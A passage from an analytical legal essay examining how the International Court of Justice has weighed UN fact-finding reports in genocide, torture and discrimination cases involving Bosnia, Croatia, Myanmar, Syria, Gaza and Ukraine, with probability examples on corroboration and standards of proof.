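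The report's independence is more debatable. The UN was neutral between Bosnia and Serbia but not about its own failure to protect Srebrenica, and Annan had been in charge of UN peacekeeping in 1995. Annan (2000), in *Srebrenica Tragedy Will Forever Haunt United Nations History*, acknowledged that the victims "had been led to believe" that the UN would keep them safe, and said he had laid out the facts as openly as he could. The report has chapters on the peacekeepers' role, the use of air power and the failure to understand Serb war aims. The judges did not distinguish between its criticism of the UN, which deserves extra weight as a statement against interest, and passages that excuse the UN, which deserve more caution.

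The report was also not fully independent of the ICTY. Its account of the executions drew on the ICTY's forensic work, and it referred readers to the indictment of the Bosnian Serb general Radislav Krstić for a summary of where and when they took place. The ICJ would have given that indictment no weight by itself. By 2007, however, two ICTY trials had tested the evidence, and the ICJ relied on those trials for its central finding. It saw "no reason to depart" from the ICTY's view that some members of the Bosnian Serb army's main staff had intended to destroy the Muslims of Srebrenica, and that this intent was established only from about 12 or 13 July.

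The UN report was more useful on how the attack developed and what Belgrade knew:

- *The aims of the attack.* The authors concluded that the Bosnian Serbs had begun with limited objectives and decided to take the whole area only after advancing with unexpected ease. An ICTY chamber reached much the same view. The late formation of the plan to kill the men later defeated Bosnia's claim of complicity, because Bosnia could not prove that Belgrade had known of it while still supplying aid.
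- *Who gave the orders.* The judges noted that the report did not establish any direct involvement by Serbia's president, Slobodan Milošević, in the massacre.
- *Awareness of the danger.* The authors described a meeting on 14 July at which the European Union's negotiator, Carl Bildt, pressed Milošević to obtain access to Srebrenica for aid workers and to its prisoners for the Red Cross. The judges cited this as evidence that Belgrade could hardly have been unaware of a serious risk of genocide.

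The point about Bildt's meeting helped Bosnia win part of its case. The judges held that Serbia had not committed genocide or been complicit in it, but had failed to prevent it. That last claim had a lower standard of proof, and Bosnia had to prove only that Serbia knew or should have known of a serious risk. The same report therefore supported one claim against Serbia but did little for another.

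The lack of evidence against Milošević is difficult to interpret because the UN report drew on the UN's files, not Belgrade's, and so was unlikely to uncover any secret orders from the government there. To strengthen its position, Serbia cited *Srebrenica*, a 2002 study by the Netherlands Institute for War Documentation (NIOD), which considered political or military liaison with Belgrade over the killings "highly improbable". The judges also read passages Serbia had not quoted. They found that *Srebrenica* concluded that Belgrade had known of the planned attack, but also that some evidence pointed against Yugoslav participation in preparing the executions. A US intelligence study reached a similar result. The lack of evidence of orders from Belgrade carries considerably more weight when several studies with different sources share it, though none of them could rule such orders out.

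### Killings proved, intent not proved

Outside Srebrenica, the judges accepted almost everything in the reports about what Serb forces had done. They found conclusive evidence of mass killings, and "fully conclusive evidence" that Bosnian Muslims had suffered systematic beatings, rape and torture. They also found that virtually all the siege incidents Bosnia described had been proved. But they were not convinced that the perpetrators had intended to destroy the Bosnian Muslims as a group.

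Bosnia argued that the pattern of atrocities proved genocidal intent, because Serb forces had done similar things in many places. The judges replied that, to count, a pattern had to be one that "could only point to the existence of such intent". They thought this pattern had another explanation, because much of the Bosnian Serb leadership wanted a larger Serb state and could achieve it by expelling Muslims instead of destroying them.

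Some of the UN material supported that reading. In August 1992 a UN special rapporteur described the siege of Sarajevo as a tactic to make Muslims and Croats flee. The judges quoted him and an ICTY finding that the main purpose of the shelling and sniping was to keep civilians in extreme fear. Bosnia had relied on the rapporteur's reports to prove that the attacks took place, but the judges used one of those reports against Bosnia when considering the reason for the attacks.

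The judges were also unwilling to adopt labels used by other UN bodies. The Commission of Experts had concluded that Omarska seemed to be "more than anything else a death camp", and a General Assembly resolution had called ethnic cleansing "a form of genocide". The International Court of Justice held that ethnic cleansing has no legal significance of its own under the Genocide Convention. Expelling a group is different from destroying it, though ethnic cleansing may accompany genocide and help to show intent.

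The ICJ's deference to the ICTY counted heavily against Bosnia. By 2007 the ICTY had convicted nobody of genocide committed outside Srebrenica and had acquitted several people. The ICJ cited these acquittals, along with cases in which prosecutors had withdrawn genocide charges or never brought them.

The argument from withdrawn charges is weak. The judges had refused to give weight to a prosecutor's decision to charge genocide, rightly reasoning that a charge is only an allegation, yet they thought a decision to leave genocide out might be significant. Prosecutors can drop a charge to obtain a guilty plea or because they have too little evidence against one defendant, and a court can infer little from either reason about what other people intended. Acquittals are better evidence because judges have heard the case, but an acquittal can also mean only that one person's intent was not proved.

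### Croatia v. Serbia

Croatia brought its own case against Serbia in 1999, over the war that began on Croatian territory in 1991. Serbia counter-claimed that Croatia had committed genocide against Serbs, particularly during Operation Storm, a Croatian offensive in 1995. The judges rejected both claims, and were unanimous in rejecting the counter-claim (van den Herik, 2015, *Introductory Note to Application of the Convention*).

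In *Croatia v. Serbia* (2015), the International Court of Justice gave "evidential weight" to a UN special rapporteur's report because of the "independent status of its author" and because UN organs had requested it for use in their own work. Relying on the report, the Court found that Croatian forces had killed Serb civilians, which established some of the facts behind Serbia's counter-claim. Killing members of a protected group can amount to genocide, but the counter-claim failed because Serbia could not prove an intent to destroy the group.

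On Croatia's claim, the judges again deferred to the ICTY's findings. The Brazilian judge Antônio Augusto Cançado Trindade (2015) dissented, drawing on UN investigations from 1992 to 1994, including those of the Commission of Experts, to argue that there had been a widespread and systematic pattern of destruction. He also argued against the high threshold of evidence. Judges given similar reports can thus disagree about genocide while largely agreeing about the reports, if they differ on how certain they must be and when they may infer intent.

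### Are independence and a mandate enough?

Neither of the reasons the judges gave in 2015 concerns how the rapporteur worked. In 2007 they had quoted the 1999 report's account of its sources and praised its care and its authors' independence. A UN mandate and an independent author make it less likely that someone wrote a report to help one side in a lawsuit, but they do much less to prevent honest mistakes. An independent investigator may believe an unreliable witness, misunderstand a military operation, or repeat an error that looks well corroborated because it has spread through other reports. A government may also refuse access to the places that matter, and the mandate itself can limit what investigators look at, as it did for the 2006 commission on Lebanon.

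In the Bosnian case, the judges set out two conflicting accounts of Batković camp without choosing between them. The UN special rapporteur, Tadeusz Mazowiecki, visited the camp in 1992 and reported that the prisoners did not complain of ill-treatment and generally seemed to be in good health. Bosnia replied that the Serbs had shown him a "model" camp. The Commission of Experts had collected accounts of frequent beatings there, including one from a man who said that guards had beaten 13 prisoners to death in the month he was held. Mazowiecki was independent and had visited in person, but if Bosnia was right, his hosts had misled him and the Commission's second-hand accounts were closer to the truth.

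Devaney criticises how the Court handles complicated facts, including its deference to UN fact-finding. His proposed remedies include more cross-examination of experts and a power to compel parties to disclose documents. The Bosnian case offers some support for both remedies.

Bosnia called András Riedlmayer to testify about his survey of destroyed religious and cultural buildings, which he had carried out for the ICTY's prosecutor. All 277 mosques in his survey were damaged, and 136 of them were almost or entirely destroyed. He had inspected 60% of his 392 sites himself and relied on photographs and other information for the rest. In cross-examining him, Serbia's lawyers attacked his method and pointed out that his survey covered only a quarter of the country. The questioning made the limits of his findings clearer, but the judges still found his work persuasive for the area it covered.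 Members of a UN commission could be questioned about their report in the same way.

Serbia had filed minutes of its Supreme Defence Council with passages blacked out, citing military secrecy and national security. Bosnia asked the ICJ to obtain complete copies. The judges refused, remarking that Bosnia already had extensive evidence, especially from the ICTY's records. They noted Bosnia's suggestion that they might draw their own conclusions from Serbia's withholding of the passages, but did not say that they had drawn any. This shows a real drawback of relying on other people's fact-finding. The ICTY's records were excellent on what had happened in Bosnia, but the missing passages might have helped to show what Belgrade had decided.

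There are still good reasons for the Court's approach. The judges could not have interviewed the survivors of an entire war again, 12 years after it ended. An independent UN report is usually a better starting point than material that either party has prepared for the case, and the opposing state has a strong incentive to find any mistakes in it. The judges also demanded more proof of intent than of the killings, so they relied most on the reports to establish the killings, where the reports were strongest.

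This defence works better for the Bosnian judgment than for the Croatian one. In 2007 the judges had ICTY findings for many of the sites, and the respondent admitted that killings had occurred, so a flaw in one UN report was unlikely to change the result. In 2015 they based a finding of killings on a rapporteur's report and explained only why they trusted its author and mandate. Croatia won on the counter-claim anyway, so an error in the report would have led to a damaging finding against it but would not have changed the result. If the result had depended on those killings, the judges would have needed to explain how the rapporteur knew about them.

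## Matching scrutiny to the stage: interim orders and final judgments

The ICJ took years to decide each of the Congolese, Bosnian and Croatian cases. People may be dying in the meantime, so a state can ask for *provisional measures*, urgent orders that protect the rights in dispute until the final judgment. The Gambia asked for them on the day it sued Myanmar, 11 November 2019, and received an order about ten weeks later. At this stage the judges accept UN reports readily and say little about how investigators made them. This is defensible up to a point, because the judges are answering an easier question than they will face in the final judgment.

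### What the judges decide at the interim stage

Before they order provisional measures, the judges must be satisfied on four points:

- They appear to have jurisdiction over the dispute.
- The rights that the applicant wants to protect are at least *plausible*.
- The measures it requests have a link to those rights.
- There is a real and imminent risk of *irreparable prejudice*, meaning harm to those rights that a later judgment could not put right.

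The judges cannot make definitive findings of fact when deciding on provisional measures. Both sides can argue everything again at the *merits* stage, when the Court makes its final decision on the facts and the law. But provisional measures are binding, and a state that ignores them breaks international law even if it later wins the case.

It isn't entirely clear what has to be plausible. An applicant needs hardly any evidence to show that it plausibly has a right, such as The Gambia's right to have Myanmar obey the Genocide Convention, but it needs a good deal more to show that the other state is plausibly violating that right. The Court's orders refer only to rights, but the judges often discuss evidence when assessing plausibility, so in practice they seem to want at least some support for the claim of a violation.

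A report based on reasonable grounds suits these questions well. Investigators with reliable, corroborated information about mass killing have shown that it is more than plausible, even though they have not proved it to the standard of a final judgment. Future harm cannot be proved in advance, and evidence of risk is rarely stronger than evidence that soldiers recently attacked a group and that the conditions behind the attack persist. The report also exists before the lawsuit starts, when the parties have had little time to collect their own evidence. Finally, the judges are deciding whether the situation calls for action now, which is close to what the Human Rights Council wanted to know when it ordered the inquiry.

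### The Gambia v. Myanmar, January 2020

According to Viswanath in *Admitting evidence of fact-finding missions*, The Gambia took most of its evidence at the December 2019 hearing from the Myanmar mission's reports, and Myanmar attacked the mission's methods. Myanmar's main legal argument was that, because genocide is such a grave charge, the judges should grant The Gambia's request for an interim order only if it was plausible that genocidal intent was the *only* inference the evidence allowed. The Gambia replied that applying this test would amount to deciding the merits.

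The ICJ sided with The Gambia in its order, *Application of the Convention on the Prevention and Punishment* (2020). The court noted the UN mission's conclusion that there were reasonable grounds to believe that serious crimes, including genocide, warranted criminal investigation. It quoted the mission's description of the attackers' actions as "a veritable check-list", and its view that the factors allowing an inference of genocidal intent were present. The court also cited a General Assembly resolution and Myanmar's own statement at the hearing that disproportionate force "cannot be ruled out". It found this evidence sufficient to make the rights The Gambia claimed plausible. Despite the gravity of the charge, the court did not have to determine intent at this stage, because provisional measures only protect rights until the final decision.

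Lighter scrutiny at the interim stage is consistent with the ICJ's normal practice of demanding stronger proof for graver charges. A graver charge makes a wrong condemnation worse, which matters in a final judgment. It also makes a wrong refusal to protect people worse, which matters more when the Court is only deciding whether to order protection.

The judges had less independent support than their list of sources suggests. The General Assembly resolution expressed "grave concern at the findings" of the mission, so it added political backing but no new evidence. Myanmar's statement was independent of the mission and went against Myanmar's interest, but it conceded only that some soldiers might have used too much force or failed to tell fighters from civilians, and that others might have failed to prevent looting. The mission was the only investigator the judges cited on genocidal intent,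 and they did not discuss its methods. Viswanath criticises the Court more generally for assuming that a mission is independent because the UN commissioned it.

The judges used the mission's reports again to assess the risk. They found that the Rohingya still in Myanmar remained "extremely vulnerable", and they ordered Myanmar to prevent genocidal acts, preserve evidence and report back periodically, as Verfassungsblog (2026) recounts. Myanmar had asked them to wait until its own commission had finished its work. That commission published a summary the day before the order, reporting evidence of war crimes but not of genocide, and the judges did not mention it.

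The Gambia had also asked for an order that Myanmar admit UN fact-finding bodies. Myanmar objected that this went beyond preserving anyone's rights. The Court refused the request, saying only that the measure was not necessary in the circumstances. The refusal was arguably a missed opportunity, because investigators who cannot enter a country have to rely largely on interviews with people who have left it. Four years later, in another case, the Court treated UN monitors' lack of access as a weakness in their evidence.

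### Syria and Gaza

Canada and the Netherlands sued Syria in June 2023 under the Convention against Torture. Neither had first-hand knowledge of Syria's prisons, but a UN commission of inquiry had been investigating the country since 2011. The Syrian Network for Human Rights (SNHR, 2023) counted 24 citations of the commission in the hearing transcript and 14 of its own work. The judges in the ICJ's *Application of the Convention against Torture* (2023) quoted the commission's statement that arbitrary detention, torture and ill-treatment were "a hallmark of the conflict", along with passages from three more of its reports. In July 2023 the commission was still describing torture as "ongoing, widespread, systematic", according to Syria Direct. This made the commission's work good evidence of a present danger as well as of past crimes. Bergin reports in *ICJ Issues Order for Provisional Measures*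 that the judges voted 13–2 to order Syria to prevent torture and preserve evidence.

The commission had worked without access to Syria. Syria did not take part in the proceedings, so nobody challenged the commission on this, and the judges did not raise the point. They could fairly have done so, since no opposing lawyer was there to look for mistakes. Still, a government that keeps investigators out and then stays away from court has weak grounds to complain if the judges rely on their findings.

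In South Africa v. Israel, the respondent did attend and did object. South Africa sued in December 2023 over Israel's military campaign in Gaza, which followed the attacks by Hamas and other armed groups on 7 October. The ICJ ordered provisional measures in January, March and May 2024. The main sources this time were not inquiry bodies. They were UN agencies that delivered aid or monitored conditions, often reporting daily:

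- In January, the judges cited the UN's humanitarian office (OCHA), the World Health Organization, and statements by UN officials and experts. They also cited statements by Israeli officials. They called Gaza's civilians "extremely vulnerable".
- In March, after South Africa alleged that famine was under way, they relied on food, health and children's agencies to find that the situation had changed enough to justify new measures.
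- In May, they relied on similar sources about Rafah, where many displaced people had taken refuge.

At the May hearing, Israel argued that UN staff had written many of these reports without access to necessary information, including information that Israel held, and often without trying to obtain it. It also said many reports drew on "Hamas sources or on those subject to Hamas intimidation". Israel cited Armed Activities, in which the Court had insisted on reliable evidence. The Court ordered new measures without responding to these arguments.

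The complaint about access was only moderately strong, because Israel could have given the judges whatever the UN lacked, and had already filed a confidential report with them. The strength of the complaint about sources depends on the fact in question. An aid agency knows first-hand how much food it has delivered, but a figure it passes on from local authorities is no more reliable than those authorities. The judges could have answered much of the objection with a paragraph explaining which kind of information they were using.

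The judges have sometimes been even vaguer. When they ordered Russia to suspend its invasion of Ukraine in March 2022, they cited a General Assembly resolution expressing "grave concern at reports of attacks on civilian facilities", but did not identify the reports. In their ruling on Armenia's December 2022 request about the Lachin Corridor, a route into Nagorno-Karabakh, they referred to the "information available" to them. Armenia had supplied press articles and material from domestic human rights bodies, but the judges did not explain why this evidence deserved weight.

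### Ukraine v. Russia in 2017

Ukraine's earlier case against Russia, brought in January 2017, went from interim order to final judgment. Under a convention against the financing of terrorism, Ukraine complained about Russian support for armed groups in eastern Ukraine. Under the International Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Racial Discrimination (CERD), it complained about the treatment of Crimean Tatars and ethnic Ukrainians in Crimea, which Russia had taken over in 2014.

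In April 2017, the ICJ (2017) refused to order any interim measures under the terrorism treaty. The judges accepted that attacks in eastern Ukraine had killed and injured many civilians. But the treaty covers only people who provide funds intending them to be used for terrorism, or knowing that they will be. Ukraine had not produced enough evidence of intention, knowledge or a terrorist purpose to make its claim plausible. Russia had pointed out that the UN, the Red Cross and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) described such attacks as violations of the laws of war, never as terrorism.

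In 2017 the judges rejected Ukraine's request for lack of evidence about state of mind, yet in 2020 they told Myanmar that they did not have to determine intent. They have not explained the difference. The reason may be that the reports covered different things. OSCE monitors had recorded convoys of tanks and artillery crossing the border, which shows little about anyone's purpose, while the Myanmar mission had addressed genocidal intent directly. If so, whether a state gets interim protection can depend on a few paragraphs about intent in an inquiry report.

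Ukraine did better under CERD. In April 2016, Russia had banned the Mejlis, the executive body of the Crimean Tatars' elected assembly. OHCHR had reported that the ban appeared to deny Crimean Tatars "the right to choose their representative institutions", and that no Crimean Tatar NGO registered in Crimea was equally representative. An OSCE mission had reported that education in Ukrainian was "disappearing" under pressure on schools and parents. The judges accepted these reports as prima facie evidence, which is sufficient unless rebutted. They ordered Russia to stop limiting the Crimean Tatars' ability to keep their representative institutions, including the Mejlis, and to ensure that education in Ukrainian was available. They did not discuss whether the UN's monitors had access to Crimea.

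### The same case in 2024

The ICJ (2024) delivered its judgment on 31 January 2024, almost seven years later. Russia wanted the judges to require fully conclusive evidence, but they asked for "convincing" evidence instead. Ukraine had to prove a significant number of discriminatory acts that together formed a pattern.

The legal definition of discrimination mattered more than the standard of proof. CERD prohibits distinctions based on race, colour, descent, or national or ethnic origin, but not those based on political opinion. A measure that looks neutral can also violate CERD if it affects one ethnic group more severely than others, unless the difference has an explanation unrelated to ethnicity.

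| Ukraine's claim | What the reports contributed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Disappearances, killings and torture | At least 42 victims of enforced disappearance by mid-2018 | Failed: the victims' politics explained the attacks |
| Raids and detentions | Police disproportionately raided Crimean Tatars | Failed: no convincing evidence that ethnicity was the reason |
| Ban on the Mejlis | OHCHR's view that no registered NGO was as representative | Failed: Russia banned it for political activities |
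| Closure of media outlets | Crimean Tatar and Ukrainian media badly affected | Failed: the reports were vague about discrimination |
| Damage to Crimean Tatar heritage | A UN committee's concern about reports of destruction | Failed: no first-hand evidence |
| Schooling in Ukrainian | Pupils fell from 12,694 to 371 in three years | Succeeded |

In its claim about violence, Ukraine used UN reports to argue that nine in ten of the people still missing were Crimean Tatars or ethnic Ukrainians. The judges said that they generally give "particular weight" to international organisations with a mandate to monitor an area, but that they also had to consider the UN monitors' lack of access to Crimea. This concern is sensible, especially about proportions, because people who monitor from outside may hear more from some communities than from others. Even if every case they list is genuine, the list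 can then be misleading about who suffers most.

The judges did not apply this caution evenly. In three consecutive paragraphs of a September 2018 report, OHCHR described the raids on Crimean Tatars, the 42 disappearances and the other ethnic groups among the victims. The judges gave "considerable weight" to UN reporting on the raids and did not mention access. They also relied on the passage about other ethnic groups, which counted against Ukraine, even though it came from the same monitors. The Council of Europe had also reported the raids, which may justify the judges' greater confidence in that evidence, but they did not say so.

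Discounting a report for lack of access can also reward the government that controls the territory, since that government could weaken the evidence against it by keeping monitors out. Russia said it had invited OHCHR to visit, and the judges did not decide who was to blame for the lack of access. They gave less weight to the monitors' statistics that Ukraine cited because of it, but they also let Ukraine, which had no access either, rely more freely on inference and circumstantial evidence.

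The discount probably made little difference to the result. OHCHR itself had described disappearances as "retaliation for their political affiliation or position", and the judges concluded that the victims' opposition to Russia explained any unequal effect. Like the UN rapporteur's account of the siege of Sarajevo, OHCHR's reporting helped to prove the violence but also supplied an explanation that defeated the claim. Ukraine had warned that a state could always escape CERD by claiming a political motive. It cited Stalin's 1944 deportation of the Crimean Tatars, which the Soviet authorities justified by accusing them of collaborating with Germany. The example is strong, but the judges did not discuss it in their reasoning.

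The judges quoted the same two OHCHR passages on the Mejlis that they had used in 2017. This time they held that it was neither the only nor the primary institution representing the Crimean Tatars, because the assembly that elects it remained legal. This does not strictly contradict OHCHR, which had compared the Mejlis with NGOs, not the assembly. Ukraine also damaged its own case by writing that the "real reason for the ban" was the Crimean Tatars' opposition to Russian aggression.

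The judges examined the evidence on cultural heritage most closely. The committee of experts that monitors CERD had said it was "deeply concerned" by reports of damage to tombstones, monuments and shrines. The judges replied that the committee had taken no position on whether the reports were accurate and had no first-hand evidence. That is a good reason to give the committee's concern little weight, but the judges did not apply the same test to a General Assembly resolution they had cited on the raids, which was also "deeply concerned about continued reports".

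### The claim about schools

The judges took the figures on schooling from OHCHR. In the 2013–14 school year, 12,694 pupils in Crimea were taught in Ukrainian. The number fell to 2,154 the next year, then to 949 and 371, while the number of Ukrainian schools fell from seven to one. Russia agreed that the decline was steep, so the monitors' lack of access did not matter here. Schooling in other languages, including Crimean Tatar, did not fall comparably.

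The judges accepted OHCHR's numbers but only part of its explanation. OHCHR had attributed the decline mainly to a dominant Russian cultural environment and the departure of thousands of pro-Ukrainian residents. That explanation helped Russia, but the judges did not believe these two factors alone could explain a fall of more than 90%. Both sides had filed witness statements about whether officials pressured parents, but the witnesses had an interest in the outcome and no reliable documents supported their statements. OHCHR had also noted reports of pressure from some teachers and school administrations.

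The judges could not conclude that anyone had harassed parents. They still found a violation because Russia had full control of the schools, had no convincing explanation for the collapse, and had not shown that it protected ethnic Ukrainians from the pressures of switching to a Russian system. An undisputed count established the unequal effect, so Ukraine did not have to prove why each family had changed schools, and it was largely up to Russia to explain the effect.

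### Why the other claims failed

A claim can fail even when the report behind it is sound. But some of the reports Ukraine used were weak on the point that mattered. Those on media closures were vague about discrimination and no other evidence supported them, while Russia produced statistics comparing closures in Crimea with closures elsewhere. The committee's remarks on heritage were similarly weak. Better fact-finding might have saved these claims.

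The reports on the raids were sound, but they did not show racial discrimination, which was all the ICJ had jurisdiction over in this case. OHCHR monitors human rights in general, and raiding someone's home because of their politics may well violate those rights. The Court found that some of Russia's stated reasons appeared to be a pretext for targeting people because of their religious or political affiliation. More reports of such raids would have helped Ukraine only if they showed that ethnicity was the reason.

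The claims about weapons failed because the judges held that supplying weapons is not providing "funds" under the terrorism treaty. OSCE monitors had access to eastern Ukraine and reported what they saw, but this reading of the law made most of their evidence irrelevant, however good it was. The treaty defines funds as "assets of every kind", so the opposite reading was at least arguable.

These explanations can overlap. Critics of the judgment said the Court failed to see beyond political discrimination. If the Court had read "based on" ethnic origin more broadly, the reports about violence and raids might have been enough.

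### The cost of crediting facts early

In August 2014, Ukraine sent Russia two diplomatic notes naming people and bank accounts that it suspected of financing terrorism. The judges held in 2024 that the notes were too vague about the alleged terrorist acts to give Russia the "reasonable grounds to suspect" that would have obliged it to freeze the money. But they found the notes detailed enough to require an investigation, and held that Russia violated the treaty by not conducting a proper one.

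Similar reasoning supports the Court's relaxed approach to interim orders. If the danger is real, people can die while the Court waits for conclusive proof, and no later judgment can undo that. A state ordered to prevent killings has usually lost little if the danger turns out to be smaller than it seemed.

Becker accepts this trade-off but warns that investigators may have worked from incomplete information and that facts the Court credits early may turn out to be wrong. By then governments, the public and other courts may have treated them as settled, and some judges may be reluctant to admit that an earlier decision was mistaken. The applicant's supporters may also expect to win a case that is much weaker than it looked. In May 2026, while the Myanmar judgment was pending, a post on Opinio Juris said that the Court's reliance on the mission in 2020 "now haunts the merits phase", because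 the judges could neither treat the mission as irrelevant nor let its conclusions replace their own.

The ban on the Mejlis shows how an interim order can conflict with the final judgment. By 11 votes to 4, the judges held that Russia had breached the 2017 order by keeping the ban, although they had just decided that the ban did not violate CERD. They refused to order Russia to restore the Mejlis because their final judgment had not confirmed their interim assessment. On schooling, they found that Russia had violated CERD but not the interim order, because the order required only that education in Ukrainian be available and OHCHR had found 318 children still being taught in it.

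The interim order on the Mejlis was not necessarily a mistake. Some plausible claims will fail on the merits, and if none did, the Court would probably be refusing protection too often. But interim orders can last a long time, and this one bound Russia for almost seven years.

The harm a mistaken order can do also depends on what it requires. The 2020 order mainly told Myanmar to avoid genocide, which the Genocide Convention already obliged it to do, and to keep evidence. It would have burdened Myanmar very little even if the Court had not gone on to find it responsible in November 2026. The Rafah order of May 2024 required much more. By 13 votes to 2, the judges told Israel to halt its offensive immediately, along with any other action in Rafah that might inflict on Palestinians conditions of life capable of destroying them as a group. Lawyers still disagree about whether that meant a complete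 ceasefire there or something narrower, according to *Did the ICJ Act Ultra Vires?*. Because a wrong order could have changed the course of a war and a wrong refusal could have led to many civilian deaths, the judges should have answered Israel's objection to the evidence, even briefly.

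## Moving from reasonable grounds to a higher standard of proof

According to The Financial Express' *Rohingya survivors expect UN's highest court to find Myanmar committed genocide*, Myanmar's lawyers argued at the merits stage that the UN mission's conclusions, which rested on the lower standard of "reasonable grounds", did not meet the standard of proof needed for a finding of genocide. The argument is right to the extent that a court cannot simply adopt a conclusion that someone else reached on a lower standard. But the judges can use the evidence that the investigators collected, add whatever else the parties have filed, and decide whether all of it together convinces them.

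Criminal courts also regularly use evidence from the same witnesses under different standards of proof. Judges of the International Criminal Court can issue an arrest warrant on reasonable grounds, and the trial judges may later convict the suspect beyond reasonable doubt, partly on testimony from the same witnesses. The warrant carries no evidentiary weight at the trial, just as the ICTY's warrants carried none in the Bosnian case. But a witness's account does not lose its value because a judge relied on it earlier under a lower standard.

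### A threshold is only a minimum

"Reasonable grounds to believe" is the minimum standard of proof that investigators had to meet before reporting a finding. Readers cannot tell from the phrase how much evidence the investigators had.

Suppose one commission has spoken to two refugees who describe killings in their village. Another has spoken to 60, in three different camps, and also has satellite images of fresh graves and a soldier's confession. Each would probably write that it had reasonable grounds to believe that soldiers had killed villagers. A court that rejected both findings because of this wording would lose some very good evidence, while accepting both because they came from the UN would mean treating the first finding as if it were as well supported as the second.

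The threshold may also affect how hard investigators look. A commission with six weeks and a long list of villages has good reason to move on from one village once it has enough evidence to meet the threshold. Judges should therefore not assume that a finding is stronger than its wording indicates, and they have to examine the evidence for each finding they want to use. Becker argues that the more clearly investigators explain how they collected and assessed their evidence, the easier it is to tell how certain a particular finding is.

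Once judges have read the evidence behind a commission's finding, the finding itself adds little. The investigators' opinion deserves some weight because they met the witnesses and could compare hundreds of accounts. But judges who read 30 statements and then treat the commission's conclusion from them as further support have largely counted the same evidence twice.

### An example with numbers

Several modest findings can add up to a strong case, as a made-up example shows. Suppose the judges have no idea whether soldiers killed civilians in a certain village, so the odds are even, or 1 to 1. They then receive a report that the killings happened. They should multiply the odds by how many times more likely such a report is if the killings happened than if they did not. If it is four times more likely, the odds become 4 to 1, a probability of 80%.

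A second report of the same strength, from an independent source, raises the odds to 16 to 1, or 94%. A third raises them to 64 to 1, or about 98%. Each report alone would have taken the judges no higher than 80%, so a court can become much surer of a fact than any of the investigators who reported it.

This works only if the sources are independent. If the killings did not happen, a mistake in one report must not make the same mistake more likely in the next. If all three reports were based on the same interviews, mistakes by the people interviewed could make all three wrong, so the probability would stay near 80%. It might rise slightly if the later authors checked the interviews and found no problems.

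The result also depends on how likely the judges thought the allegation was before they read any report. If they started at 10% (odds of 1 to 9), they would reach only about 31% after one report and about 88% after three independent ones.

Courts do not calculate this way. Nobody can measure whether a report is four or six times likelier, many sources are only partly independent, and the ICJ has never said what percentage counts as "fully convinced". Judges can also disagree about the same evidence. In the Rohingya case, the Court found genocide by nine votes to six, according to *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained* (2026). The example is still useful because it identifies two questions that judges can ask without numbers: how easily the report could exist if the event never happened, and whether the same mistake would have misled the other sources.

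### False corroboration

Reports that look independent may all rely on one witness. In the Bosnian case, the judges followed a footnote and found that this was true of one of the claims on forced pregnancy. The causes are usually ordinary. Several organisations interview the same survivor, perhaps because one local charity introduces them all. An author copies a figure from an earlier report, and the next author cites both. Lawyers cite a UN report and a General Assembly resolution based on it as if they were separate evidence. Similarly, hundreds of social media posts may all contain the same video.

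Witnesses can also influence each other. People who fled the same village may spend months in one camp discussing what happened, and by the time investigators arrive, some may, even in good faith, describe things they heard about as things they saw. Their accounts still support one another, but less than the same number of independent accounts would.

To check whether reports support each other independently, judges have to trace each claim back to the first person who made it. If two reports share an odd mistake, such as the same wrong date, one author probably copied from the other. Evidence of a different kind also helps. A satellite image showing that a village burned down between two dates supports a survivor's account of arson, even if the survivor had talked to many people beforehand, but it does not show who started the fire.

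When two inquiry bodies both withhold their witnesses' names, outsiders cannot tell whether they interviewed the same people. If the witnesses agreed, the two bodies could compare their lists privately and publish only the number of names in common, which would usually not identify anyone.

### Patterns and details

Suppose that a commission reports killings in ten villages, that each account is 80% likely to be right, and that the accounts are independent of one another. The chance that all ten are right is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%. The chance that at least five are right is about 99%. The judges could be almost certain that soldiers had killed people in at least half of the villages. They would still expect about two of the ten accounts to be wrong, without knowing which.

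A commission's report can be strong evidence of a pattern but fairly weak evidence of any one incident in it. In 2005 the ICJ found that Ugandan troops had killed civilians on a large scale but declined to rule on individual incidents, which is a sensible way to use such reports. A state that needs to prove only the pattern should not make its case depend on proving every incident. A respondent that disproves two incidents out of ten does little to weaken the evidence of a pattern, unless the errors reveal a flaw that could also affect the other eight.

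A shared fault, such as one interpreter misunderstanding the same word in all ten villages, could make every account wrong. In the extreme case where the accounts are either all right or all wrong, the chance that at least five are right falls from 99% to 80%, and adding ten more villages with the same interpreter would not raise it.

Each added detail makes an account less likely to be entirely true. Suppose it is 80% likely that soldiers killed the villagers. If they did, it is 80% likely that they came from a particular battalion, and if they came from that battalion, it is 80% likely that its commander ordered the killings. Each step looks fairly safe, but the whole account is only 51% likely to be true. A report may therefore be good evidence of what happened in a village but poor evidence of who ordered it.

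How investigators select incidents is another problem. Becker notes that many reports on large conflicts use a few incidents as illustrations, and that critics have long worried about human rights investigators treating anecdotes as evidence. Whether ten well-documented massacres can show what happened in several hundred other villages depends on how the investigators chose them. If they chose villages whose survivors had reached the border, they may have missed both the least violent places and those where nobody survived.

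Proving more incidents may also do little to explain why the soldiers acted. If a massacre is equally likely whether the army wants to expel a group or destroy it, proof of the massacre doesn't favor either explanation, and neither does proof of another like it. This matters most in genocide cases, where the ICJ infers genocidal intent from conduct only if no other inference is reasonable. Opinio Juris argued that this rule and the "fully conclusive" standard are designed to make findings of genocide rare.

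### Powers the ICJ already has

In August 2025 Becker argued that the Court should pay more attention to how investigators worked and less to which institution appointed them. The Court has most of the powers it would need to do this.

| What the judges can do | Basis |
|---|---|
| Read how the investigators worked and what they rejected | No special power needed, once a party has filed the report |
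| Ask for the underlying statements, images and documents | Article 49 of the Court's Statute, for the parties; Article 34, for international organisations |
| Have an outside expert check images or data | Article 50 of the Statute |
| Call the report's authors to testify | Article 48 of the Statute and Article 62 of the Rules of Court |
| Shift the burden of proof | The Court's case law, which lets the burden vary with the type of fact |
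| Draw an *adverse inference*, a conclusion against a party because it withheld evidence | The Court's case law; Article 49 requires a formal note of any refusal |

The easiest of these is to read the report's account of its methods. Becker wants judges to ask how the investigators found and questioned witnesses, whether those witnesses could speak freely, and how the investigators decided whom to believe. Judges should also ask whether the team had the right specialists for findings on subjects such as military targeting or forensics, and how it ruled out other plausible explanations. If the mandate was written on the assumption that one side was guilty, judges need to know what the investigators did to correct for that.

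He thinks examples of testimony that the investigators did *not* accept are especially helpful. The probabilities show why. Suppose a commission believes 80% of the true accounts it hears and 20% of the false ones. An account it believes is then four times likelier to come up if it is true, which is the figure used earlier. Other commissions might be more trusting or more sceptical:

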